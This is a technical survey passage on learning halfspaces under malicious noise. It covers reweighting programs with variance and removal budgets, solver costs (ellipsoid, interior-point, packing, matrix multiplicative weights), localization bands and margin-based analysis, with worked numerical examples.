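If σ̄² is below 0.9, there is no solution. The weights must total at least 90 and no point is closer to the origin than √2, so the mean squares along the two axes add up to at least 1.8, and at least one of them must be 0.9 or more. If σ̄² is too high, solutions exist but give less protection. At σ̄² = 8, ten corrupted points at distance 8.4 can keep full weight. Their combined pull of 84 exceeds the clean points' 81 and reverses the classifier.

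If ξ is set too low, the solver may find no solution, or it may return weights for which the guarantee does not hold. Suppose ξ = 0.05 while a tenth of the data is dirty. The weights must now total 95, so the dirty points must have a combined weight of at least 5. If they are at distance 10, the mean square is at least 5.9 and the solver reports that no solution exists. If they are at distance 3.3, weight 1 on everything is valid and the solver reports success. The bound on the dirty points' pull is then σ̄√ξ · n, or about 31.6, but their actual pull is 33. This second outcome is worse because the solver's output gives no sign that the guarantee has failed.

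If ξ is too high, the solver can discard good data. At ξ = 0.4, it could give weight 0 to the 40 clean points furthest from the vertical axis and weight 1 to everything else. The remaining clean points would then pull with strength 29 and the planted points at distance 3.3 with strength 33, so training would again produce a reversed classifier even though the weights meet every condition.

### Can the data set the budgets?

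In both papers, Shen derives the budgets ξ and σ̄² from assumed constants rather than estimating them from data. Zeng and Shen do the same in their sparse version.

A small change to the program would remove the need for either σ̄² or ξ. If σ̄² is reliable, the program can drop ξ and maximise the total weight instead. The ideal weights are still feasible, so the maximum is at least the number of clean examples, and both properties that Shen's proof requires hold with the true dirty fraction in place of ξ. If ξ is reliable instead, the program can minimise the largest weighted mean square, and the minimum will be no higher than the value for the clean data. In the planar example, this second version recovers the ideal weights exactly. Both versions remain convex.

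It is much harder to do without both the corrupted fraction and the covariance. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, a 2024 survey, notes that not knowing the corrupted fraction usually matters little, with exceptions such as when the covariance is also unknown. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, explain both the rule and the exceptions for estimation problems. Their method runs an existing algorithm with a series of assumed corruption levels. It keeps the answer from the lowest level that agrees, within the promised errors, with the answers from all higher levels. The resulting error is at most about three times what the algorithm would achieve if given the true level. They leave open whether something similar works for regression or gradient descent.

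They also prove that no method can handle an arbitrary corruption level and an arbitrary variance together. Suppose nine tenths of a sample sits at 0 and one tenth at a distant value. If the distant tenth is genuine, the clean data has a large variance. If it is corruption, the clean data has zero variance. The mean of the clean data differs between the two cases, but the sample is the same. A learner choosing ξ and σ̄² therefore needs outside knowledge to decide whether any distant cluster is genuine.

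### A gap in the count of dirty examples

Shen's proof of the lemma that at most 2η₀n examples are dirty does not cover the noise rates in the main theorem, as Li pointed out in 2026. The proof assumes that η₀ is between 1/8 and 1/4, but the theorem applies the lemma with η₀ at most 2⁻³². The lemma requires only 32·log(1/δ) examples, which is 147 for δ = 0.01. With 147 examples and such a small η₀, the Chernoff bound exp(−η₀n/3) is practically 1, so it gives no useful limit on the probability that more than 2η₀n examples are dirty.

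Li's repair requires (3/η₀)·log(1/δ) examples, which brings the Chernoff bound down to δ for any η₀ up to 1/4. At η₀ = 2⁻³², this is about 1.3 × 10¹⁰ · log(1/δ) examples, or about 59 billion for δ = 0.01. Zeng and Shen already state their version of the lemma in the repaired form.

The lemma fails at some sample sizes outside its proven range. With two billion examples and η = η₀ = 2⁻³², the allowance 2η₀n is 0.93, so a single dirty example exceeds it, and the chance of at least one is about 37%. But one dirty example among two billion can do very little damage, and Li calls the gap benign.

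Shen's theorem still holds with the repaired lemma. Li expects the theorem's hidden constant to grow by a factor of about 2³², but it doesn't need to change for most dimensions because the theorem already requires 2¹⁷ · d · log⁴(8d/(εδ)) examples. For d = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 450 billion, well above the 59 billion that the repaired lemma requires. The lemma can require a larger sample than the theorem only below roughly 100 dimensions.

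The repaired requirement is easy to meet at practical noise rates. At η₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, about 1,400 examples are enough to control the number of dirty examples. But Shen's guarantee of a good classifier does not cover a noise rate that high. At the highest rate it covers, a sample of 450 billion examples would contain about 100 dirty ones.

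## What does it cost to solve the program?

The program has n unknown weights and one condition on a d × d matrix, so the time needed to solve it depends on both n and d. General-purpose methods solve it in polynomial time, but their running time grows much faster than the size of the data. Specialised methods take time close to nd, roughly the time needed to read the data once.

### The eigenvector test

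The largest eigenvalue of M = (1/n) Σ qᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ shows whether given weights meet the variance condition. If they fail, the matching unit eigenvector v also helps the learner find better ones, because

(1/n) Σ qᵢ(v·xᵢ)² ≤ σ̄²

is a linear inequality that every valid set of weights satisfies and the current one violates.

In the planar example with ten points planted at (10, 0), giving every example full weight exceeds the budget along v = (1, 0). In the resulting inequality, each planted point has a coefficient of 100, each clean point has a coefficient of at most 2, and the right side is 200. This one inequality therefore limits the planted points' combined weight to 2, whatever weights the clean points have.

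Forming M takes about nd² operations, and a full eigenvalue computation adds about d³. The power method is faster because it repeatedly multiplies a random vector by M without forming M, which takes about nd operations each time. A modest number of multiplications gives the top eigenvalue to within 10%.

### The ellipsoid method

Shen's 2025 algorithm uses this test inside the ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems. It works in the n-dimensional space of weights:

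1. Start with a ball that contains every set of weights between 0 and 1.
2. Test the centre, first against the simple conditions (each weight between 0 and 1, total weight at least (1 − ξ)n) and then against the variance condition.
3. If the centre passes, return it. If it fails, the violated inequality rules out at least half of the current region.
4. Enclose the remaining part in the smallest possible ellipsoid and go back to step 2.

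The method is slow because each new ellipsoid is barely smaller than the last. Each step is guaranteed to multiply the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(n+1))), a reduction of about 0.005% for n = 10,000. The method therefore takes on the order of n² steps, times a logarithm. Each step takes about n² operations to update the ellipsoid and nd² for the test, so the total is of order n⁴ + n³d². With n = 10,000 and d = 100, that is 2 × 10¹⁶ operations before the logarithm. The method also works only if the valid weights fill a region with some volume, which the slack in Shen's two budgets provides.

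Shen (2023), in *PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise in Nearly Linear Time*, gives a lower figure of about d² steps and nd⁴ operations, or 10¹² operations in this case. That looks too low, because the number of steps depends on the number of unknowns, which here are the n weights, not the d coordinates of a classifier.

### Interior-point methods

Interior-point methods are the usual choice for semidefinite programs of moderate size. They add a penalty that grows without limit as the weights approach the edge of the valid region, and take Newton steps while gradually reducing the penalty. The worst-case number of steps is of order √(n + d) times a logarithmic factor, but in practice a few dozen are usually enough.

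Each Newton step solves n linear equations in n unknowns, which takes about n³ operations. The total over all steps is of order n^3.5 when n is larger than d, or 10¹⁴ for n = 10,000. Storing the n × n matrix of coefficients takes 800 megabytes at n = 10,000 and 80 gigabytes at n = 100,000. The variance condition contributes a matrix of rank at most d(d + 1)/2 to the equations, and when n is much larger than d², a solver can use this to reduce each step to about nd⁴ operations. For n = 1,000,000 and d = 100, that means 10¹⁴ operations per step instead of 10¹⁸.

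Even this is far from practical at the sample sizes in Shen's theorem. At d = 100, the theorem requires about 450 billion examples, and a single pass over them takes 4.5 × 10¹³ multiplications.

### Recasting the problem as a packing program

A packing semidefinite program has the form

maximise Σ qᵢ subject to qᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵢAᵢ ⪯ I,

where every Aᵢ is positive semidefinite. The name comes from the analogy of fitting as many items as possible into a container, where each item takes up some room and none frees any. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (2021) rewrites nearly the same outlier-removal program in this form, with weights between 0 and 1 and a bound on the top eigenvalue around a fixed centre.

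For the halfspace program, each Aᵢ has two blocks. The first is xᵢxᵢᵀ/(nσ̄²), which encodes the variance condition. The second is an n × n block with a single 1 in position i, which encodes qᵢ ≤ 1. The removal budget needs no block because the program maximises the total weight, and the maximising weights are valid if they sum to at least (1 − ξ)n.

Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, used this structure to estimate an average from corrupted data faster. Their problem is harder in one respect, because variance must be measured around the unknown true mean. They fix a guess for the mean and look for weights that make the variance around it small. If the guess is good, such weights exist and give an accurate weighted average. If it is bad, the dual program, a covering program, gives a matrix whose top eigenvector points roughly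 along the line from the guess to the true mean. Moving the guess along that line cuts its distance from the true mean by at least a quarter, so about log d rounds are enough. The halfspace program measures variance around the origin, so it needs no such search.

Their running time is of order nd/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the corrupted fraction. Earlier methods with comparable accuracy took at least nd². But the factor 1/ε⁶ is very large when little of the data is corrupt, and the halfspace program would have the same problem. A packing solver returns a total weight within a factor 1 − α of the maximum in about nd/α⁶ steps. If 1% of the sample is dirty and ξ = 0.02, the solver must reach 98% of full weight, while the ideal weights guarantee only that the maximum is at least 99%, so α can be at most about 0.01. Then 1/α⁶ is 10¹², and for n = 10,000 and d = 100 the solver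 takes about 10¹⁸ steps, more than an interior-point method would.

### Matrix multiplicative weights

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, removed the running time's dependence on the corrupted fraction. They started from filtering, which repeatedly downweights the points that are extreme along the top eigenvector. One round takes about nd operations, but an adversary can spread the dirty points over d orthogonal directions. The filter may then need a separate round for each direction, for a total of about nd² operations.

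Their remedy is to look along many directions at once, using a method called matrix multiplicative weights. With variance measured around the origin, as the halfspace program requires, one round goes as follows:

1. Compute M for the current weights and add it to the sum of the matrices from earlier rounds. Call the sum S.
2. Form U = exp(λS)/tr exp(λS), where exp is the matrix exponential, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and λ is about 1 divided by the top eigenvalue at the start.
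3. Give each point the score xᵢᵀUxᵢ.
4. If the weighted average score is small, leave the weights alone. Otherwise reduce the weights of high-scoring points.

U's eigenvalues are nonnegative and sum to 1, so U assigns weights to d orthogonal directions. A point's score is the weighted average of its squared projections onto those directions. As λ approaches 0, the weights become equal and the score becomes the point's squared length divided by d. As λ grows, all the weight moves to the top eigenvector and the method becomes ordinary filtering.

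Suppose d = 100 and M has eigenvalue 10 along 20 bad directions and 1 along the other 80. With λ = 1/10, the first round gives each bad direction a share proportional to e¹ = 2.72 and each ordinary direction one proportional to e^0.1 = 1.11. The 20 bad directions get 38% of the total, and dirty points along any of them get high scores in that same round. Bad directions that remain after a round get larger shares in the next, because S accumulates.

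A simple way to carry out step 4 is to multiply each point's weight by 1 − s/s_max, where s is the point's score and s_max is the largest score. Each group then loses weight in proportion to its contribution to the total score, so as long as clean points contribute less than half the total, they lose less weight than the dirty ones.

Computing U exactly would take about d³ operations beyond those needed to form M. Dong and colleagues avoid this by approximating the scores with random projections and a truncated series for the exponential, so the whole procedure takes about nd operations, up to logarithmic factors. In 2019 they considered packing and covering solvers not yet practical, but they could run their own scoring rule on real data. A simple implementation handled 1,024-dimensional data, and a faster approximate one handled 8,192 dimensions. Those experiments measured how well the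 scores detect outliers and did not test classifier learning.

| Method | Order of operations | n = 10,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One exact eigenvector test | nd² | 10⁸ |
| Ellipsoid | n⁴ + n³d² | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Interior-point | n^3.5 | 10¹⁴ |
| Packing solver, α = 0.01 | nd/α⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Matrix multiplicative weights | nd | 10⁶ |

All these counts leave out constants and logarithms, which matter most in the last row.

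### A halfspace learner in nearly linear time

For Gaussian data, a fast mean estimator is enough to learn a halfspace. If x is standard Gaussian and y is its correct label, the average of √(π/2)·yx is the target vector w*. Shen points out in the 2023 paper that a learner can therefore run the algorithm of Dong and colleagues on these products. This takes nearly linear time and tolerates noise of order ε/log(1/ε), but it needs about d/ε² examples and relies on the data being Gaussian.

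Shen's main result covers every isotropic log-concave distribution. The learner tolerates malicious noise up to a small constant times ε, uses about d/ε examples and runs in time md·log⁴(1/ε), where m is the number of examples and both bounds omit further logarithms. The learner keeps the overall scheme of Awasthi and colleagues, which improves the classifier in about log(1/ε) phases, each using examples from a narrower band around the current boundary. Earlier learners fell short on at least one of these guarantees. For example, a simple averaging method by Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio also takes time of order md, but tolerates noise only of order ε/√d.

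Shen first simplifies the variance condition. The original scheme bounds the mean square of w·x only for vectors w within some distance r of the current classifier u. Shen instead uses a constant bound over all unit directions. This still keeps the mean square for those vectors at order b² + r², because (w·x)² is at most 2(u·x)² + 2((w − u)·x)² and |u·x| is at most the band's half-width b. The learner can then use matrix multiplicative weights without restricting the directions.

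The procedure no longer solves the program exactly. Let λ* be an upper bound on the ideal weights' mean square in any direction. The learner starts with full weight on every example that survives pruning and estimates the top eigenvalue. It stops once the estimate is at most 1,500λ*. Until then, it runs batches of up to 8·log d rounds of scoring and downweighting. Each batch brings the top eigenvalue down to three quarters of its value at the start of the batch or to 1,350λ*.

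The downweighting is safe because clean points can contribute at most λ* to the average score, whatever U is. The learner reduces weights only when the average score is far above λ*, and Shen's constants keep the clean points' share of the total score below 1/90. Clean points therefore never lose more total weight than dirty ones. Dirty points can lose at most ξn, so the total weight removed is at most 2ξn.

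The limit of 8·log d rounds comes from a general inequality for matrix multiplicative weights. Let L be the top eigenvalue at the start and T the number of rounds. After each round, the average score is at most L/4. Because weights only go down, the inequality then bounds T times the final top eigenvalue by

2T · L/4 + (11/9) · L · log d.

Dividing by T = 8·log d leaves about 0.65L, which is below the required 0.75L.

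The final weights total at least (1 − 2ξ)n instead of (1 − ξ)n, and their largest mean square can be 1,350λ* instead of λ*. Both losses are constant factors, so the noise tolerance stays proportional to ε, but with a smaller constant. The logarithmic factors also matter to the running time. With d = 100 and squared lengths of up to 10,000λ*, the worst case is about seven repetitions of 37 rounds, and later rounds in each repetition take more computation because they involve all the earlier matrices. The total is about 4,900 passes over the data, or about 5 × 10⁹ operations for n = 10,000, excluding the overhead of the random projections.

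Training the classifier takes less computation than solving the semidefinite program. Shen's proof only requires a weighted hinge loss to be within a constant of its minimum. Stochastic gradient descent, which updates the classifier using one randomly drawn example at a time, achieves this in about d steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each step takes on the order of d operations, so training time hardly depends on the sample size.

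### The constant-noise setting

In 2025, Shen proved only that the algorithm that tolerates a constant noise rate runs in polynomial time, and left open whether a linear-time algorithm could match its guarantee. Li's 2026 analysis of the same approach also gives a polynomial bound.

The weighting step does not seem to be the obstacle. The 2023 procedure needs only a bound on the clean points' mean square and a limit on the length of all points, and both hold in the 2025 setting. The 2023 procedure's looser weights would weaken the bound on the dirty points' pull by a factor of about √1,350, or 37. Since that bound grows with the square root of the noise rate, the tolerable rate would fall by a factor of about 1,350, from 2⁻³² to about 2⁻⁴², which is still a constant.

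Training is harder to speed up. The 2025 proof relies on the gradients cancelling at the exact minimum of the weighted hinge loss, and a nearly minimal loss does not guarantee that they nearly cancel. For example, the function |z| is almost at its minimum when z = 0.001, but its slope there is still 1. The hinge loss has the same kind of corner. Shen believes a suitable smooth loss would make a nearly linear-time algorithm possible. This fits the explanation above, because the gradient of a smooth loss must shrink as the loss approaches its minimum.

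A large margin can also reduce the computation. Shen notes that randomly projecting the data to about (1/γ²)·log n dimensions preserves the margin up to a constant factor. With γ = 0.1 and n = 1,000,000, that is about 1,400 dimensions, ignoring constants, even if the original data had 100,000.

### Bounding higher moments

The program can also bound the average of qᵢ(w·xᵢ)²ᵗ for some t above 1, which can raise the tolerable noise rate but makes the problem much larger. At t = 1, the condition is that a quadratic polynomial in w is never negative, which an eigenvalue computation can check. At t = 2, the polynomial has degree four, and deciding whether such a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general.

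Li's program therefore requires the polynomial to be a sum of squares, which is a stronger condition that a solver can check. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals v(w)ᵀGv(w) for some positive semidefinite matrix G, where v(w) lists all products of t coordinates of w. When w has two coordinates and t = 2, the list is (w₁², w₁w₂, w₂²) and G is a 3 × 3 matrix. The coefficient of w₁²w₂² is then G₂₂ + 2G₁₃, so different matrices can represent the same polynomial, and the solver has to search for G as well as the weights.

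In d dimensions, the side of G is the binomial coefficient C(d + t − 1, t). The solver must also match every coefficient of the polynomial, and there are C(d + 2t − 1, 2t) of them. For d = 100:

| t | Moment | Side of G | Memory for G | Coefficients to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | second | 100 | 80 kilobytes | 5,050 |
| 2 | fourth | 5,050 | 204 megabytes | 4,421,275 |
| 3 | sixth | 171,700 | 236 gigabytes | 1,609,344,100 |

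The number of coefficients is the tighter limit. A standard interior-point solver sets up one equation per coefficient, and at t = 2 the table of equations would fill about 156 terabytes. Li's overall running time is n raised to a power proportional to t, and the sample size is itself d raised to a power proportional to t. Using fourth moments is realistic only in low dimension. At d = 20, G is a 210 × 210 matrix and there are 8,855 coefficients, which a standard solver can handle.

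## How does reweighting near the boundary tolerate noise proportional to the target error?

To reach error ε, Awasthi and colleagues solve the weighting program about log₂(1/ε) times, each time on a narrower band of points around the current boundary. For isotropic log-concave data, their learner runs in polynomial time and tolerates any malicious noise rate up to Cε, where the constant C does not depend on the dimension d or the particular distribution. The best earlier guarantee for an efficient learner on such data was a noise rate of order ε³/log²(d/ε), achieved by deleting outliers outright. No learner can tolerate more than a constant times ε, so only a larger C could improve the tolerated rate.

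Learning theorists call this narrowing "localization". Balcan, Broder and Zhang used bands in 2007 to reduce the number of labels a learner needs, but they ignored how much computation this would take.

### The algorithm

The learner starts from a unit vector u whose angle with the target w* is below 90 degrees. Either a random vector or its negative qualifies, so the learner can try both and test the results. Each phase has a half-width b, a radius r and a loss scale τ, and all three shrink by the same factor from one phase to the next. If that factor is one half, a phase goes as follows:

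1. Draw fresh examples and keep those in the band |u·x| ≤ b. (The first phase keeps everything.)
2. Solve the weighting program on the kept points, but impose the variance condition only for candidate vectors, meaning those of length at most 1 and within distance r of u.
3. Rescale the weights to add up to 1. Find a candidate w whose weighted average of the loss max(0, 1 − y w·x/τ) is within a small constant of the minimum.
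4. Scale this vector to length 1, make it the new u, and halve b, r and τ.

The candidates lie around u rather than the origin, so finding a top eigenvector is no longer enough to check the variance condition. The solver must instead maximise the weighted mean square over the intersection of two balls, which known methods can do in polynomial time.

### Why a fixed error inside the band is enough

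Two halfspaces at a small angle θ disagree only on a thin wedge, and most of the data in that wedge lies close to u's boundary. A point at distance t from this boundary is in the wedge only if it lies at least t/tan θ out in the direction of the tilt, which is rare once t is several times θ.

For Gaussian data, the two halfspaces disagree with probability θ/π, and a band of half-width b = 2θ contains all but about 2% of the disagreement. For every isotropic log-concave distribution, the share of the disagreement outside the band falls exponentially in b/θ.

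Suppose u has error e, so its angle with the target is θ = πe, and set b = 2θ. The next vector v also lies at an angle of at most about θ from u. Outside the band, v and the target each disagree with u on at most 2% of e, so v's error there is at most about 0.04e. The band itself holds about 0.8b, or 5e, of the clean data. To bring the total error down to e/2, v therefore needs an error inside the band of at most

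(0.5e − 0.04e)/5e ≈ 9%.

This figure stays the same as e shrinks. Each phase only has to solve an easy problem, classifying 91% of the clean points in its band correctly. Because the band is narrow, this gives a small overall error.

The narrowness also helps the adversary. The adversary knows u, so it can put every dirty example inside the band, while only a fraction of order b of the clean examples fall there. The fraction of dirty examples in the band can therefore reach about η/b. In the last band, b is of order ε, so a method that tolerates some constant fraction of dirty examples in every band tolerates a noise rate of order ε.

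### The phases for ε = 0.01

Halving the error six times takes it from 1/2 to 1/128, or about 0.8%. Awasthi and colleagues' formula gives seven phases because their proof starts from the trivial error bound of 1. The table uses Gaussian data with b = 2θ and a noise rate of η = 0.1%, and assumes that the adversary puts all its examples in the current band.

| Phase | Error at the start | Half-width b | Share of clean data in the band | Largest dirty share in the band |
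|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | no band | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 1.57 | 88% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.79 | 57% | 0.18% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.39 | 31% | 0.33% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 0.20 | 16% | 0.64% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.10 | 7.8% | 1.3% |

By phase 6, the dirty share is almost 13 times the noise rate. In the same band, it could reach 40% at η = 5%, and most examples could be dirty at η = 10%.

### Why bands alone are not enough

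Hinge-loss minimisation on the whole sample tolerates noise of order ε²/√d. Bands and a rescaled loss together raise this to order ε/√d, ignoring logarithms.

The rescaling is necessary because all the clean points in a narrow band are close to the boundary. In phase 6, |w*·x| is typically below 0.1, so under the ordinary hinge loss even the perfect classifier has an average loss of about 0.94. Good and bad classifiers then have nearly the same loss. With τ = b/20, or about 0.005, the perfect classifier's average loss falls to about 0.024, while every misclassified point still has a loss of at least 1.

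The remaining factor of √d comes from dirty points of ordinary length. With d = 10,000, a typical clean point has length 100, spread over all directions. A dirty point in the phase 6 band can have the same length but lie almost entirely along one direction in which a candidate w differs from u. Since r is about 0.05, w·x can then be about 5, and the loss on that point about 1,000. Such points can change the average loss by 1 even if they are only one in a thousand. In general, a single loss can be of order √d, so the dirty share η/b has to stay below about 1/√d.

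Label noise doesn't cause this problem, because the points still follow the clean distribution and rarely line up in this way. Awasthi and colleagues tolerate this milder noise at a rate of order ε with bands and rescaling alone, because clean data has small variance in the band. Under malicious noise, the adversary can make this variance large, and the weights make it small again.

### The variance budget inside a band

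The budget has to be large enough for the clean points in the band to meet it along every candidate vector. A candidate w is u plus a correction of length at most r along some unit vector v. As in Shen's 2023 procedure,

(w·x)² ≤ 2b² + 2r²(v·x)²

for every point in the band. The mean square along w is therefore of order b² + r², provided that the mean square of the band's clean points along v stays below a constant however narrow the band is.

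For Gaussian data, the part of x perpendicular to u is independent of u·x, so restricting u·x to a band leaves the mean square along each direction perpendicular to u at 1. In a general log-concave distribution, the two can depend on each other. Awasthi and colleagues project the data onto a plane containing u and v, where the density falls at least exponentially with distance from the origin. The probability that a point lies in the band and also has |v·x| above t is then at most of order b·e^(−ct), for a constant c. The band has probability at least of order b. Dividing the first probability by the second cancels b, so |v·x| has an exponential tail within the band and the mean square along v is bounded by a constant. An earlier version of their paper had a weaker variance bound, which reduced the noise tolerance by a logarithmic factor.

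In phase 6, b is about 0.098 and r is about 0.049, so the mean square of clean Gaussian data along a candidate is at most about b²/3 + r² = 0.0056, compared with 1 along a typical direction. Shen and Zhang (2021) point out in *Attribute-Efficient Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* that the budget falls from a constant to order ε² over the phases, whereas related robust learners usually use a fixed one.

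### How the weighted loss tracks the clean loss

The learner minimises a loss on weighted, partly corrupted data, but its error depends on the clean data. The variance bound keeps the loss on the weighted data close to the loss on the clean data for all candidate classifiers at once. Here the bound limits the loss itself, whereas in Shen's 2025 method the same kind of bound limits the gradient of the loss.

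Let ξ bound both the dirty share in the band and the share of weight that the program may remove, and let σ² be the variance budget. The loss on any example is at most 1 + |w·x|/τ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dirty examples add at most about

ξ + √ξ · σ/τ

to the weighted average loss. Weight missing from clean examples can hide some of their loss, but the same calculation bounds the hidden amount by about the same expression, because the clean points also have a mean square of at most σ². Call this bound the gap. Both σ and τ are proportional to b, so σ/τ does not change from phase to phase, and a small enough constant ξ makes the gap small in all of them.

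The guarantee for v, the vector that the phase selects, follows from a chain of inequalities:

error of v in the band
≤ clean loss of v
≤ weighted loss of v + gap
≤ weighted loss of w* + gap
≤ clean loss of w* + 2 × gap.

The first step holds because every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1. The third holds because w* is itself a candidate, so the minimiser does at least as well. (The full proof adds small constants for sampling error and for approximate minimisation.)

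A small τ keeps the loss of the target w* low, because w* has a positive loss only on points with |w*·x| below τ, which make up a share of order τ/b of the band. But dividing by a smaller τ also magnifies the loss on dirty points. In the Gaussian example, τ = b/20 gives w* a clean loss of 0.024. If the budget is twice the mean square of the clean data, σ/τ is about 22. With ξ = 10⁻⁶, the gap is then about 0.022, so the error in the band is at most 0.024 + 2 × 0.022 = 6.8%, below the required 9%.

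### How small the constant is

A dirty share of one in a million in the last band corresponds to a noise rate of about 8 × 10⁻⁸, so this calculation proves tolerance only up to about 10⁻⁵ times ε. At the 1.3% dirty share in the table, the gap would be about 2.5, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The proven tolerance is this low largely because the gap scales with the square root of the dirty share, so a gap 100 times smaller requires a dirty share 10,000 times smaller.

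The general proof gives a far smaller C. Shen's 2021 paper expresses its settings in terms of a few unspecified constants of log-concave distributions, and C is below 10⁻¹⁸ whatever their values. The theorem therefore describes how the tolerable noise rate scales. Halving ε halves that rate, and raising the dimension doesn't lower it. The theorem doesn't predict the noise rate at which the algorithm would fail in practice.

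A learner can avoid losing a constant factor, but only with much more computation. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns halfspaces on Gaussian data to error η + ε, where ε is now the excess over the noise rate, even when the adversary chooses which examples to replace. Its running time is about d^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithms in the exponent. For d = 100 and an excess of 0.1, that is 100¹⁰⁰ steps. The algorithm also needs a separate sample of clean unlabelled points.

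### Shen's sharper count of examples

Valid weights exist once the sampled clean points in the band meet the variance budget. To guarantee this, the general theorem that Awasthi and colleagues used requires about d³ points. It requires this many because it estimates every average of (w·x)² to an accuracy of order b², and it accounts for how large the values can be but not for how rarely the largest ones occur.

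Using Rademacher complexity, a finer measure based on how well a class of functions can fit random signs, reduces the requirement to about d². Another standard tool, the Hanson–Wright inequality, needs tails as light as a Gaussian's, which log-concave data may not have.

Shen separates the parts of (w·x)² that need statistics from those that don't. In the inequality above, the 2b² bound holds for every kept point by construction. The other term, averaged over the sample, is at most 2r² times the top eigenvalue of (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. Because r² is now outside the average, the learner only needs this eigenvalue to stay below a constant and no longer has to estimate anything to accuracy b². The matrix Chernoff inequality guarantees such an eigenvalue bound with about d points, up to logarithmic factors.

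| Analysis | Examples grow with d as | Labels grow with d as |
|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | d³ | d² |
| Shen and Zhang | d² | d |
| Shen, 2021 | d | d |

Shen's algorithm uses d/ε examples and d labels, each times logarithmic factors. The 1/ε arises because the algorithm discards points outside the band. If each phase of the Gaussian example keeps n points, the six phases draw about 26n examples, almost half of them in phase 6, but only the 6n kept points need labels. As ε shrinks, the number of examples drawn grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of labels grows roughly with the number of phases. The label count is close to the best possible, since Shen and Zhang show that even without noise, a learner that chooses which labels to request needs on the order of d·log(1/ε) of them.

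Shen's version can also label every weighted point instead of a random subsample, because each band contains only about d of them.

### Why each phase needs fresh examples

The band in each phase depends on u, and u depends on the examples from earlier phases. If the learner reused those examples, the clean points in the new band would not be independent draws from the clean distribution restricted to that band, and the matrix inequality would not apply. Drawing new examples in each phase restores independence. A learner with a fixed dataset can also get independence by splitting the data in order of arrival into one part per phase, as long as the adversary chose each dirty example without seeing later clean ones.

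Every phase also has to succeed, because the proof needs w* to be within distance r of u at the start of each one. A failed phase could leave w* outside that distance, and no later step would bring it back. Shen therefore allows phase k a failure probability of δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)), so that the total is less than δ/2 however many phases there are.

### What the method needs from the clean data

Log-concavity guarantees that a band of half-width b holds a share of the clean data proportional to b, that a halfspace's error is proportional to its angle with the target, and that little disagreement lies outside the band. It also gives the exponential tails used in the variance bound. Awasthi and colleagues expect their analysis to extend to distributions that are nearly log-concave. Shen suggests in the 2023 paper that the faster version would work for a broader family of distributions whose tails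 still fall at least exponentially.

The target also has to pass through the origin. The usual way to encode an offset, appending a constant coordinate to every point, doesn't help because the extended data has no variance along that coordinate and so isn't isotropic. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* (2026) removes this restriction for label noise, but does not cover corrupted points. Its learner reaches an error within a constant factor of the best halfspace's, with or without an offset, in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

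The argument fails if the clean data has a margin (a gap around the true boundary), even though a margin makes learning easier without noise. Later bands then contain fewer and fewer clean points, while the adversary can still put all its examples there, so the corrupted share of those bands can approach 100%. Awasthi and colleagues acknowledge that their proof needs clean points fairly close to the boundary. They add that data without such points is typically easier to learn from and might need separate treatment.

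## How can one round of reweighting tolerate a constant noise rate?

When the clean data has a margin, a learner can drop the bands and reweight the whole sample once. Shen's 2025 algorithm does this and tolerates a constant rate of malicious noise, regardless of the target error or the dimension. It requires both a margin and clean data that comes from a limited number of log-concave clusters. The proof extends the analysis of ordinary hinge-loss training in Talwar's *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, which works out when clean examples influence training more than corrupted ones.

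### Dense pancakes

We can replace each example (x, y) with the single vector z = yx, which reflects the examples labelled −1 through the origin. A classifier w is right about an example exactly when w·z is positive. The hinge loss becomes max(0, 1 − w·z), and an example with positive loss pulls w in the direction of z.

For a unit vector w and a half-width τ, the pancake around z is the set of examples z′ with |w·z′ − w·z| ≤ τ, a slab perpendicular to w. It is ρ-dense if it contains at least a share ρ of the clean examples. With w = (1, 0) and τ = 0.1, the pancake around the point (0.5, 3) with label +1 includes the point (−0.45, −7) with label −1, because multiplying by the label reflects that point to (0.45, 7). It excludes the point (0.45, 2) with label −1, which is reflected to (−0.45, −2).

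Density matters because if a classifier misclassifies a point with a dense pancake, it also misclassifies, or only barely classifies correctly, every clean example in that pancake. All of these examples have positive loss, and each pulls the classifier towards the target w* with strength at least γ. The classifier can keep making this mistake only if the dirty examples pull equally hard in the opposite direction. This argument does not require the loss to be small, and it also applies to some other losses, such as a truncated logistic loss.

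Log-concave clusters have dense pancakes. Suppose such a cluster has variance at most 1/d in every direction and lies on one side of the true boundary. Along any direction w, all but a fraction β of its points lie within 2·log(1/β)/√d of its centre. A pancake of half-width 4·log(1/β)/√d around any of those points therefore contains almost the whole cluster. In a mixture of k equal clusters, the density falls to about 1/k. Talwar points out that the proof needs dense pancakes only along the learner's final direction, so a learner with some clean validation data could check the condition there.

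### Why aligned dirty points stop ordinary training

Talwar assumes that all points lie within distance 1 of the origin, so the linear sum norm of ηn dirty examples is at most ηn. The clean examples in a pancake exert a pull of order γρn. Ordinary hinge-loss training therefore tolerates a malicious noise rate of order γρ.

An adversary reaches the full ηn by placing every dirty point at distance 1 in the same direction. The example on the line, with 98 clean points at distance 1 and two dirty ones at distance 100, shows that this can reverse the classifier. Dividing all distances by 100 gives a margin of 0.01. Every clean z now equals 0.01, so every pancake around a clean point has density 1, the best possible. Training still reverses the classifier, because this happens once η exceeds γ/(1 + γ), or about 1%, and the adversary controls 2% of the points.

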